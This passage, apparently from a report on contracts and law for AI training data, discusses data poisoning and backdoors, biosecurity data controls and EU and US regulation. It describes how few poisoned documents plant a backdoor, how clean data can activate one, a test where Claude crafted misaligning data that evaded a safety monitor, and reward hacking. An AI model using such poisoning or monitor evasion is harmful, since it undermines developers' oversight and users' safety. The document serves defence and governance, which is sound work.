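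The agencies acknowledge that filtering such data is "a best-effort endeavor" and that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods. They also say suppliers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. A certificate backed by such evidence would be more useful because a buyer could check it.

### Quarantine, testing and records

In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, now including Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, released a revised guide to AI supply chains. The revised guide, published in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, gives the buyer more of the work. It advises the buyer to keep outside data on isolated systems, scan it automatically for malicious content and poisoning, and move only data that passes basic checks to internal systems. The Australian Cyber Security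 Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the revisions, lists quarantine and testing among the additions.

The 2026 guide links to the earlier guidance but does not itself recommend a certificate of clean data. It recommends that contracts include security requirements, audit rights and a clear division of responsibility. It also recommends that buyers require an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components that can include the sources of its training data. Under the guide, suppliers should report security incidents when they discover them, which would cover some of the problems missed by a certificate that applies only "at the time of publication".

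The agencies acknowledge that testing has limits too. They warn that poisoning can be hard to detect in large datasets, especially when the data was compromised at its source, and that it is hard to verify how well many security tools work. They also say that attackers are already poisoning training data, but they give no examples.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) expects even less from detection. It assumes that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". The code therefore requires developers to document where their public training data came from, and recommends that they record at least each page's address and the date and time they obtained it. If somebody later reports a poisoned page, a developer with those records can check whether it copied the page, and whether that was before or after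 the attack.

The code also requires developers to release hashes for model components they share, and to repeat safety evaluations on any released model they plan to use rather than rely only on the supplier's results. The European standards body ETSI adopted these provisions in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Neither document calls for a certificate that the data is clean.

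The law firm Stevens & Bolton describes the code's supply chain principle as making security requirements flow down to suppliers. A developer would normally do this with a flow-down clause. The code's wording is softer than this description, because developers "shall" investigate an outside provider but only "should" ensure that the provider follows the code, and "should" marks a recommendation.

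A supplier's promise to follow the code concerns its conduct, so somebody has to be able to verify that conduct. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned, leaves verification to standards bodies and certification firms. ETSI now refers readers to a companion document on assessing whether an AI system meets its standard.

### How little poison is enough

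Whoever controls a linked web page can change what later downloaders receive from it. The 2025 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners puts the cost of gaining enough control to poison a large image dataset at roughly $1,000 in many instances, and at $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M. These estimates come from research published in 2023, so today's prices may differ, and they do not show that anyone has carried out such an attack. The same research suggested that malicious edits could reach as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in the copies that developers download.

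An attacker may need to control far less than that. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the researchers used.

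A warranty expressed as a percentage therefore gives little protection against backdoors. If a supplier sells 10 million documents and warrants that 99.9% of them are free of poison, 10,000 could be poisoned without breaching the warranty. That is 40 times as many as the study needed to create a backdoor.

Reading a sample does not help much either. If 250 of the 10 million documents are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is

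1 − (1 − 0.000025)^*n*

A sample of 1,000 documents has about a 2.5% chance of including a poisoned one. To raise that chance to 95%, the buyer would have to read about 120,000 documents, and would still have to recognise the poisoned one.

Sampling works better against a different problem, which researchers call emergent misalignment, where a model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an experiment with training sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect data in varying proportions. The wider misbehaviour appeared once the bad share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. At those levels, a buyer who reads 100 examples is almost certain to find some bad ones, provided that a reader can tell they are bad.

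Automated screens can check every document but can miss harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which the researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and would pass a safety monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The researchers had deliberately made the test one-sided by letting Claude practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker usually couldn't do, and Anthropic has other defences. Still, the result means that a supplier's data could be harmful even if the supplier truthfully certified that it had passed a serious screen.

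A certificate that names the tests used can help an attacker, who can then practise evading them. A supplier can reduce this risk by giving the details only to buyers, in confidence, and a buyer can run further tests that it keeps secret.

### When clean data makes poisoned data work

All these tests examine a dataset by itself, so they can miss poisoning. Clarke and colleagues found that data that appears harmless alone can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data.

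The main experiment used a harmless behaviour, answering in German. The researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 sequences of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

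Longer training did not explain the result, because a model trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture required still gave no German answers. The researchers found the same pattern in other settings, including one involving reward hacking, where a model games the test for a task instead of doing the task properly.

| Suspect data | Unwanted behaviour when the trigger is present | Rate with suspect data alone | Rate when mixed with clean data |
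|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete names for birds | Answering as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of reward hacking | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled pictures of digits | Misreading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The reward-hacking result bears most directly on safety, although the effect is smaller. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. Every training set in that experiment had 970 examples, so the mixture with 20% suspect data contained only 194 bad examples, yet it had more effect than a training set made up entirely of bad examples.

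The proposed explanation is that the suspect data alone does not show which of its features goes with the unwanted behaviour. All the suspect lists combine a number task with the name Michael, and the model mostly associates German with the task. The clean lists show the same task without any influence from German, which leaves the name as the remaining explanation for the German.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. Let *s* be the number of suspect examples and *n* the number of clean ones, and let *q* measure how closely the clean task resembles the suspect one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The share of the behaviour that the model learns to show when it meets the trigger is then

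*T* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*s* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

With the researchers' values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 suspect lists alone give a share of 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the pattern, so it proves little that 76% is close to the measured 72%.

If there is only a little poisoned data, the 2025 guidance advises developers to add enough clean data to outnumber it. This has had mixed results: clean data made no difference in the study by Souly and colleagues, but it weakened the poison in some other research that Clarke and colleagues discuss. In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, adding more clean data also reduced the effect once the poisoned share became very small. They mainly tested two small language models on data built for the purpose,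 and did not test training from scratch. Nobody yet knows how often clean data weakens poison in commercial training.

### Two true certificates and a backdoor

Suppose a developer buys the 5,000 suspect lists from one supplier and the 100,000 clean lists from another. Each supplier has trained a model on its own dataset, found nothing wrong, and truthfully certified that result. The developer then trains a model on the combined datasets, and that model has a backdoor.

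A promise about how one dataset will affect a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the other data that the developer will use. The supplier of the suspect lists doesn't know what its customers will add, and a developer is unlikely to disclose its full training recipe. If the contract contains the exclusion in Contreras's sample clause, the supplier also owes nothing in this case, because the problem arose only because the buyer combined the lists with other data.

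A promise about what people did to the data still has a definite meaning. For instance, a supplier could warrant that nobody had inserted material to change a model's behaviour. Whether that is true of the suspect lists doesn't depend on what the developer adds to them.

A certificate that data has not been poisoned does not cover accidental poisoning. Clarke and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train one model on the output of several specialised models. If one of these has an unintended trait, its output could act as the suspect data and the others' output as the clean data. Only a developer that tests a model trained on the final mixture has a chance of noticing this. On Calabresi's reasoning, the developer should be responsible for this test because nobody else has all the data.

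### What a supplier can certify

A hash lets a buyer check that a file has not changed since the curator published it. For a dataset of links, the 2025 guidance recommends that the curator attach a hash for each item and that downloaders discard any file that no longer matches. This will also discard some harmless files, because websites often resize their pictures.

A hash on the same web page as the file gives less protection, because an intruder who replaces the file may be able to replace the hash too. A digital signature deals with this problem. The curator uses a secret key to produce a code for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The agencies want whoever makes a later change to sign it too, and recommend a permanent log of changes that no single party can secretly rewrite.

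Hashes and signatures do not show that the data was sound to begin with because, as NCSC-NZ warns, they do not cover changes made before publication. If a curator signs a file that is already poisoned, the signature only shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. Pages copied straight from the web have no earlier approved version, so a hash can only show that they haven't changed since the crawler saved them.

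| Statement by the supplier | How a buyer can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These are the files that the curator published | Compare the hashes | Whether the files were already poisoned |
| This organisation approved this version | Check the digital signature | Whether the organisation was careful |
| Each page came from this address at this time | Inspect the log and compare some pages with public web archives | Who wrote the page, and why |
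| The supplier ran these tests, with these results | Repeat the tests on the same files | Anything the tests cannot detect |
| No employee inserted data to change a model | Inspect the record of changes and interview staff | What outsiders inserted |
| The data will have no harmful effect on any model | No reliable method exists | |

Researchers are working on the problem in the last row. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), for example, is about predicting from training data whether a model will become misaligned. A reliable forecast would make a certificate about effects more plausible, but the supplier would still need to know which model and what other data the buyer planned to use.

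### A claim after a backdoor

Suppose a developer pays $200,000 for a set of customer service conversations. It adds data from three other sources and fine-tunes a model on the mixture. Four months later, a customer discovers that a certain phrase makes the model hand out refund codes. The developer spends $1.5 million on investigating, retraining and helping its customers, then tries to recover the money from the supplier, but the contract caps liability at the price of the data.

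If the supplier certified only that there was no "known compromised data", the developer must prove that somebody at the supplier knew of compromised data when it signed. Emails or test results might show this, but if the supplier never tested the data, there may be no such evidence. If the supplier instead gave an unqualified warranty against planted text, its knowledge is irrelevant, and the developer must show that the text was in the files at delivery and that somebody planted it on purpose.

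Here the hashes help the buyer. The 2025 guidance recommends that buyers sign a dataset when they receive it. If the developer did so, and its copy still matches both that signature and the supplier's hash, then none of the developer's employees inserted the text later. This addresses the difficulty Contreras saw in proving that software was infected before installation.

A developer cannot prove a breach from the model's bad behaviour alone. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model trained on several ordinary, benign datasets appeared misaligned under a widely used test, partly because the test counted answers it shouldn't have. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment could depend on seemingly minor properties of the data, including answer length. A supplier could cite both papers to argue that the behaviour came from a flaw in the test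 or an accident of formatting. These arguments are weaker when a backdoor reliably makes the model give out refund codes in response to one phrase.

Next, the developer has to trace the backdoor to this supplier. If it knows the trigger phrase, it can search all four sources for it. The search might turn up 300 planted conversations in the supplier's files, which would be strong evidence. But it might also find the same text in pages that the developer scraped itself. The supplier can then argue that the backdoor would have appeared anyway. If the developer removed duplicates before training and recorded only one source for each text, it may not know that the text came from both places.

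When a search finds nothing, the developer can remove one source at a time, retrain, and see whether the backdoor disappears. One model per test isn't enough. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* warns that models trained identically except for their random starting numbers can differ in how misaligned they become. Training three models without each of the four sources, and three more on the full mixture, takes 15 runs. At $20,000 a run, that costs $300,000, which is more than the liability cap.

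The experiment by Clarke and colleagues shows why this test can also mislead. Removing either the suspect number lists or the clean ones would eliminate the German answers. A court that asked only whether the backdoor would have appeared without a supplier's data would have to answer no for both suppliers, even though one sold only clean data. To see how the sources interact, the developer would have to train on all 15 combinations of its four sources, which takes 45 runs and costs $900,000. A developer that used the data to train a large model from scratch could rarely afford even one repeat.

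Research such as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) may lead to cheaper methods. The paper investigates whether harmful answers can be matched to training examples by comparing how each would change the model's parameters. A supplier's lawyers would still want to know how often such a method identifies the wrong examples.

Finally, the developer must prove its loss. A party that suffers a breach of contract generally can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, so the supplier may argue that a quick repair would have been enough. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 35 steps of further training on correct health data reduced one model's misaligned answers to 0.5%. The supplier would cite this result and offer to pay only for those 35 steps.

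A developer that has just found one hidden trigger can reasonably reply that it doesn't trust a repair that might only hide the trigger better. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard repairs removed misbehaviour on ordinary questions but left it in place for questions that resembled the original training. A judge might accept this argument for a system that issues refunds but not for one that suggests recipes.

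The cap limits the developer's recovery to $200,000 of its $1.5 million loss, even if it wins every argument. If it has a 50% chance of proving a breach and then a 40% chance of tracing the backdoor to that breach, the claim is worth $40,000 before legal costs, enough to pay for two training runs.

### Why a weak certificate can still be useful

Few suppliers will fear a claim worth so little, but a certificate can still change their behaviour. A supplier that has found poisoned text in its data can sell it "as is" if nobody asks. Once a buyer requires the certificate, the supplier must either disclose the problem or lie. Lying may be fraud, and a liability cap often doesn't limit liability for fraud. A certificate that covers only "known" poisoning is therefore useful in the case that worried Akerlof, where the seller knows about a defect and the buyer doesn't.

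Whoever signs the certificate also has a reason to ask colleagues what they checked. A manager may be unwilling to sign after hearing that nobody checked anything. This deterrent is weaker if managers learn that the safest course is not to ask, so the buyer should tie the certificate to specific work. A contract might include this term:

> The supplier has recorded the source and retrieval time of every document and run the tests listed in the schedule. Its staff have not inserted anything intended to change a model's behaviour. If the supplier learns that anyone else has done so, it will tell the buyer within five days.

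It is much easier to prove that a supplier broke a promise to keep a log and test the data than to prove that the data harmed a model. The developer can ask for the log and the test results, and if the supplier has none, the developer can prove the breach without training runs. The contract could then entitle the developer to a full refund without proof that the missing test would have found the poison.

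The records are also useful outside lawsuits. If a supplier sold the same conversations to ten developers and one developer finds a planted phrase, the supplier's sales records show whom to warn, and the log of sources shows which other datasets may contain text from the same place. Developers who recorded the details that the UK code recommends can check their own copies within hours.

Buyers might treat a certificate as a substitute for testing, because a purchasing department can file a signed form much faster than engineers can quarantine a dataset and train trial models on it. The 2026 guide is better in this respect, because the buyer has to test the data even if it comes from a reputable supplier.

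Curators of large public datasets are the least likely to provide certificates, although the agencies think certification should start with them. Volunteers who give data away have no more reason to sign a certificate than to give the warranty that Creative Commons dropped. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

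## Biological data and promises made by the recipient

A certificate that data has not been poisoned covers only tampering. Hazardous data, such as an accurate table of the mutations that help a virus evade vaccines, is dangerous even if nobody has tampered with it, and greater accuracy can make it more dangerous. The useful promises therefore have to come from the recipient, about who they are, what they will do with the data and who else will get it.

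An indemnity from the recipient would add little, because no laboratory could pay for the damage an epidemic causes. Where databases require promises from recipients, the main means of enforcement is the threat of cutting off access. Two of the largest databases have terms designed to protect scientific credit and privacy, so those terms are only partly suited to hazardous data.

### The GISAID access agreement

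Laboratories around the world use GISAID to share the genetic sequences of influenza viruses, the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 and several other pathogens. New users must identify themselves and accept GISAID's Database Access Agreement before they receive a login. In the influenza version, GISAID (2011) requires users to:

- share the data only with other authorised users;
- credit the laboratory that obtained each specimen and the laboratory that submitted the data;
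- make their best efforts to collaborate with the laboratory that obtained the specimen;
- keep the data out of other influenza sequence databases, unless GISAID has authorised the operator.

These terms reassure laboratories that nobody will publish their data without credit, but have little to do with misuse. Users promise to obey the law, but the agreement doesn't mention AI or forbid research into making a virus more transmissible. GISAID supplies the data "as-is" and disclaims all warranties.

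Any breach of the GISAID agreement automatically ends the user's rights. GISAID can also end the agreement without cause on 30 days' notice, and a user who objects has to go to arbitration in Germany.

GISAID audits its users, including those who receive a direct data feed. *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (GISAID, 2026) describes four feeds that GISAID cut off. One went to a developer who had promised a dashboard showing only aggregate figures on coronavirus variants. According to GISAID, visitors could use the dashboard to download details of more than 17 million viruses, and the developer had published a tool that gave anonymous access to the data. GISAID says another user, an evolutionary biologist, had passed data and login details to people outside the agreement. It cut off the other two feeds without a leak, complaining that one dashboard was often out of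 date and that most of another developer's data packages no longer attracted downloads. All four users kept their ordinary access, though GISAID accuses three of them of misrepresenting what happened. In a letter to one of the four, GISAID (2026) asked the user to confirm that they had deleted the data.

A custodian that doesn't need a court can enforce its terms quickly, but it can also interrupt research before anyone has established a breach. In March 2023, GISAID suspended the accounts of a group of scientists pending an investigation, after data generators affiliated with China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention complained about the scientists' use of certain data (GISAID, 2023). The group had been analysing samples from the Wuhan market associated with early COVID-19 cases.

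### What NIH's users certify

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the world's biomedical research and holds genetic data from hundreds of thousands of volunteers. To obtain controlled data, a senior researcher describes a project to an NIH committee, and the researcher's institution signs a Data Use Certification.

| | GISAID's influenza agreement | NIH's certification |
|---|---|---|
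| Permitted use | Research and medical development, within the terms | Only the approved project |
| Who may receive the data | Other authorised users | People whom NIH has approved for the project |
| Length of access | No fixed term | One year, renewable |
| Duty to report a breach | None | Within 24 hours, with a written report three business days later |
| Duty at the end | Stop using the data | Destroy the data and anything derived from it, apart from encrypted copies needed for record-keeping |
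| Indemnity | None | None, and each party bears its own losses |
| AI models | Not mentioned | Treated as derived data |

The institution certifies that the description of its planned research is "truthful and accurate". NIH can't easily check those plans in advance.

The certification also includes a term more relevant to hazardous data, in which users state that they are not aware of significant potential for their research to harm participants, their communities or national security. As with other knowledge qualifiers, a user who hasn't looked into the risks can sign this honestly. But users who become aware of such a danger after signing must tell NIH within 24 hours.

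NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) extends these duties to models. A generative model trained on controlled data, including its parameters, counts as derived data. Researchers may train one if NIH has approved that use, but they can share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must delete the model when the project closes, though they may ask to renew the project to keep it. They may not paste controlled data into a public chatbot. NIH describes the restrictions on models as interim until it issues further guidance.

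The agency is concerned that a model may memorise volunteers' data and leak it, as a related NIH notice explains. But the rule applies to every generative model trained on the data, even one that has memorised nothing. This makes the rule strict but easy to apply, since nobody has to test what the model learned. MedBiquitous, which develops standards for medical education, has published a more selective data agreement. It forbids exposing data to AI tools if the tools lack suitable limits on use or the institution can't purge the data from them afterwards.

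### A misleading research request

A case at Cleveland State University shows how a false description can get past these checks. Judge White (2025) recounts in *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* that Pesta, then a professor there, asked NIH in April 2018 for data from a study of young people in Philadelphia, giving his topic as cognitive differences between the sexes. A month earlier, his collaborator John Fuerst had written that this would be "a sneaky way" to get data for research on race and intelligence, according to an email quoted in a New York Times investigation, *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026). Pesta denies misleading NIH and points to later requests that mentioned intelligence.

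In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst and two others published a paper suggesting that genetics might partly explain differences in test scores between Black and white Americans. Mainstream geneticists have rejected the group's work as biased and unscientific. Researchers at other universities complained, and NIH told Pesta to stop using the data. But about a year later, while still investigating, NIH approved Pesta's request for data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which covers more than 11,000 children.

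NIH announced in May 2021 that Pesta had done research that didn't match one of the approved requests, uploaded data to an unapproved server in the Netherlands and failed to report the 2019 paper when renewing access. NIH banned Pesta from its repositories for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever given a lead researcher. Cleveland State then dismissed Pesta, and in November 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the claim that the dismissal violated Pesta's right to free speech.

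These penalties worked on someone who could lose a job and future access. They were much less effective against Fuerst, who, according to NIH, apparently still had Philadelphia data and refused to destroy it.

The ABCD data also spread. The ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* clarifies that none of the 16 papers on race and intelligence thought to have used the study's data had done so. However, an associate who had received the data from the papers' author later published results based on it. The children and their parents had no contract with any of these people, and the study's leaders decided not to tell the families.

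Known breaches are rare. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 in 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, or about 0.1%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported another 40 between then and May 2024. In ten of these, researchers failed to cite an NIH database in a publication. NIH imposed penalties in eight cases and often imposed none when researchers reported themselves and quickly fixed the problem.

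The low rate is weak evidence that users keep their promises, because NIH finds breaches through annual reviews, self-reports and whistleblowers. GAO found that NIH did not proactively audit users' security. One NIH programme, All of Us, does conduct random audits. It also requires users to analyse the data on NIH's own cloud platform, which raises an alarm if someone moves a large amount of it.

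### Selling human data abroad

False identities are another weakness. McIntire reports that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. NIH had begun rejecting new requests from China and other "countries of concern" that April.

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars American companies from selling bulk sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies with specified ties to them. Genomic data on more than 100 Americans counts as bulk, even without names.

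An American seller can still supply most other foreign buyers, but it must make the buyer promise by contract not to sell or license the data to those countries or people. The seller risks penalties if it omits this clause, and the law requires it to report any known or suspected breach to the department within 14 days of learning of it.

The clause binds only the first buyer. A German buyer must promise not to resell to a Chinese company, but the rule doesn't require it to get the same promise from a French customer. The rule also excludes pathogen data found within human datasets. It protects Americans from foreign governments that might use their genomes for blackmail or surveillance, but doesn't address models trained on viral data.

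### Biosecurity data levels

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose access conditions that depend on how dangerous the data is. Their scheme sorts data into five "biosecurity data levels" according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None |
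| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
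| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more transmissible, virulent or evasive than known natural strains | Pre-screening |

The idea grew out of a 2025 meeting held 50 years after the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary meeting endorsed controls on data, and several of them helped write *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a companion article in Science. Nearly all biological data would stay at level 0; The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the restricted share at about 1%.

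At levels 3 and 4, the scheme depends less on the recipient's honesty than NIH's does. Researchers would sign an agreement limiting them to a public-interest project, but they would work inside a "trusted research environment", where they would send their code to the data and only checked results could leave. Researchers who trained a model on high-hazard data there could not take its raw weights away.

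Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, while new biological data remains expensive to produce. Controlling the data may therefore achieve more than controlling the other two. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the worry is about specialised models trained on DNA, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

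The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, left out viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tasks about viruses. Evo 2, trained on genomes without the viruses that infect complex organisms, was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Some members of Bloomfield's group then trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and at identifying coronavirus variants that escape immunity. The experiment supports the claim that data matters, but it also shows that anyone who has the missing data can reverse a developer's omission.

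Much of that data is already public, and the proposal covers only new data. It assumes that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements. If models can learn enough from public sequences, the levels would need to be revised.

Researchers who favour open data object that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, notes that the levels might have restricted much early work on the coronavirus, including studies of how its spike protein binds to human cells. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, which helps once officials recognise it. But researchers may need data on related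 viruses in the weeks before, and a laboratory that has never had access would need time to develop expertise.

Existing controls give some idea of the burden that data restrictions impose. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes a neuroscientist who, when starting a project with ABCD data, discovered that it now fell under an unfamiliar federal security standard. Stricter rules can also push researchers into workarounds. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) adds that the most competitive AI models depend on very large amounts of general data, so leaving out large parts of it puts a model at a disadvantage.

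To limit these drawbacks, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write clear rules for both private and public laboratories. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. NIH's committees can take months, and their refusals are hard to challenge. The disputes over GISAID also suggest that a custodian shouldn't be the only judge of its own users. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that these measures wouldn't help much if other countries published the same kinds of data openly.

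### Removing the data before training

A developer can also remove hazardous material itself. If the model never learns the material, later users don't have to promise anything about it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a project involving EleutherAI, the group that had released The Pile. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dangerous biology filtered out. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, showing more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training.

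A filtered model could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, so a chatbot with a search engine could find much of what the developer had removed.

Filtering may have a smaller effect on hacking skills, because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which most developers want their models to have. Knowledge of how a particular biological virus behaves is probably harder to work out from unrelated text.

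Filtering and access controls depend on each other. Evo 2 was easy to retrain on the viral sequences left out of its training data because those sequences were still available. Restricting access to new data would make this harder, which Bloomfield and colleagues think could make it safer to release models openly. But they don't want each developer to decide alone what counts as dangerous. If a developer says it removed hazardous data, outsiders can check this only indirectly, by testing the model.

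### Do the terms follow the model?

Suppose a university laboratory gets level 3 data on the condition that it uses the data only for vaccine research. It trains a model and, in breach of its agreement, gives a copy to a start-up, which posts the weights online. A student in another country downloads them.

The data's custodian can ban the laboratory but has no contract with the student. It also lacks the copyright claim that authors brought against companies that received Books3 second-hand, because measurements of a virus are facts, which American copyright law doesn't protect. European law separately protects some databases against copying, but a trained model may not contain a substantial part of the database.

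Thomson Reuters claimed that Ross had induced LegalEase to break its contract. The custodian might also bring such a claim against the start-up if the start-up knew about the agreement and persuaded the laboratory to break it. The claim would not seem to apply to the student, who only found a file on a website. The start-up could attach a licence that forbids dangerous uses, but the audit by Jewitt and colleagues found that such restrictions usually disappear from licence labels between a model and an application.

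Even the laboratory could dispute whether GISAID's agreement covers a model trained on the sequences. The agreement defines data to include "derivatives or other enhancements" of the sequences, but the laboratory could argue that this means corrected or annotated sequences, not a model. GISAID would have a stronger case if the model could reproduce the sequences on request, because releasing the model would then distribute the data itself.

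The Justice Department's rule makes a similar distinction. In one of its examples, the American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and licenses it worldwide, including to its parent. If the subsidiary knows or should know that users can extract the training data, that licence counts as a prohibited sale of the data. The duty comes from the law, so it applies even if the subsidiary promised nothing.

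That approach suits privacy better than biosecurity. A model that can't reproduce any patient's record no longer contains most of what made the data sensitive, but a model trained on viral sequences may have learned how to design a more transmissible virus even if it can't reproduce any of them. NIH's rule avoids this problem because it applies according to what data the model was trained on, and it requires each new recipient to be an approved user. But it also relies on the first recipient to keep the model from reaching unapproved users.

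The trusted research environment is more reliable because the researcher never holds the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that before a model leaves, its developers complete specified safety tests and agree to safeguards on its use, but those promises bind only the people who make them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes controlling access to the model instead, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools. If the developer keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own service, the student must accept the developer's terms, and the developer can watch for misuse and close the account.

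## Where law overrides or dictates the contract

Contract law can do little about a student who downloads a leaked virus model, because the student has not agreed to anything. Legislation applies to people and companies whether or not they agreed to it. It can also dictate what a contract must contain, as the US Justice Department's rule on bulk data sales does, or cancel a term that both sides signed. The European Union has more detailed rules on training data than the United States, which relies more on disclosure and on what the federal government requires as a customer.

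| Rule | Applies from | Defects it reaches | Who is responsible, whatever the contract says |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Poisoned data, and some missing rights in personal data | The provider of the high-risk system, with help from its suppliers |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | August 2025 | Missing rights, and illegal content to a small extent | The developer of a general-purpose model |
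| EU Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Poisoned data and perhaps hazardous data, if somebody is hurt | The manufacturer, and makers of defective components |
| EU model clauses for public buyers | Voluntary | Missing rights and poisoned data | Nobody, until a contract includes them |
| US General Services Administration's AI clause | 19 October 2026 | Poisoned data, indirectly | The company that signs the federal contract |
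| US False Claims Act | Long in force | Any defect that somebody lied about | Whoever made the false claim or caused it |
| California's training-data disclosure law | January 2026 | Missing rights | The developer, including some companies that fine-tune |

### Written agreements for high-risk systems

The AI Act places most of its duties for a high-risk system on the provider, usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include tools for recruitment and credit scoring and some safety components of machinery and medical devices, but not cooking assistants.

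But suppose the supermarket uses the general chatbot behind its cooking assistant to rank applicants for bakery jobs. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if its contract makes the developer responsible for compliance. The article mentions contracts that allocate the duties differently in only one case, where a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system.

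The developer must then give the supermarket technical documentation, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. But the developer has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. A clause in the developer's terms can therefore leave the supermarket with all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to perform them.

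Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers that train models for high-risk systems to know where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The data must also be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. A provider can therefore ask a supplier about tampering and about the source of personal data. The high-risk requirements don't deal specifically with copyright, abuse images or research on pathogens.

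Article 25(4)'s list does not include the word "data", though a labelling firm plainly supplies a service and a dataset is presumably a component. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) assumes that the duty covers data suppliers and suggests they might disclose the general content of the data, their quality checks, any known gaps and the results of bias tests. These disclosures are not warranties, and a curator could hand over every record and still sell the data "as is", because Article 25(4) doesn't require anyone to pay if the information is wrong.

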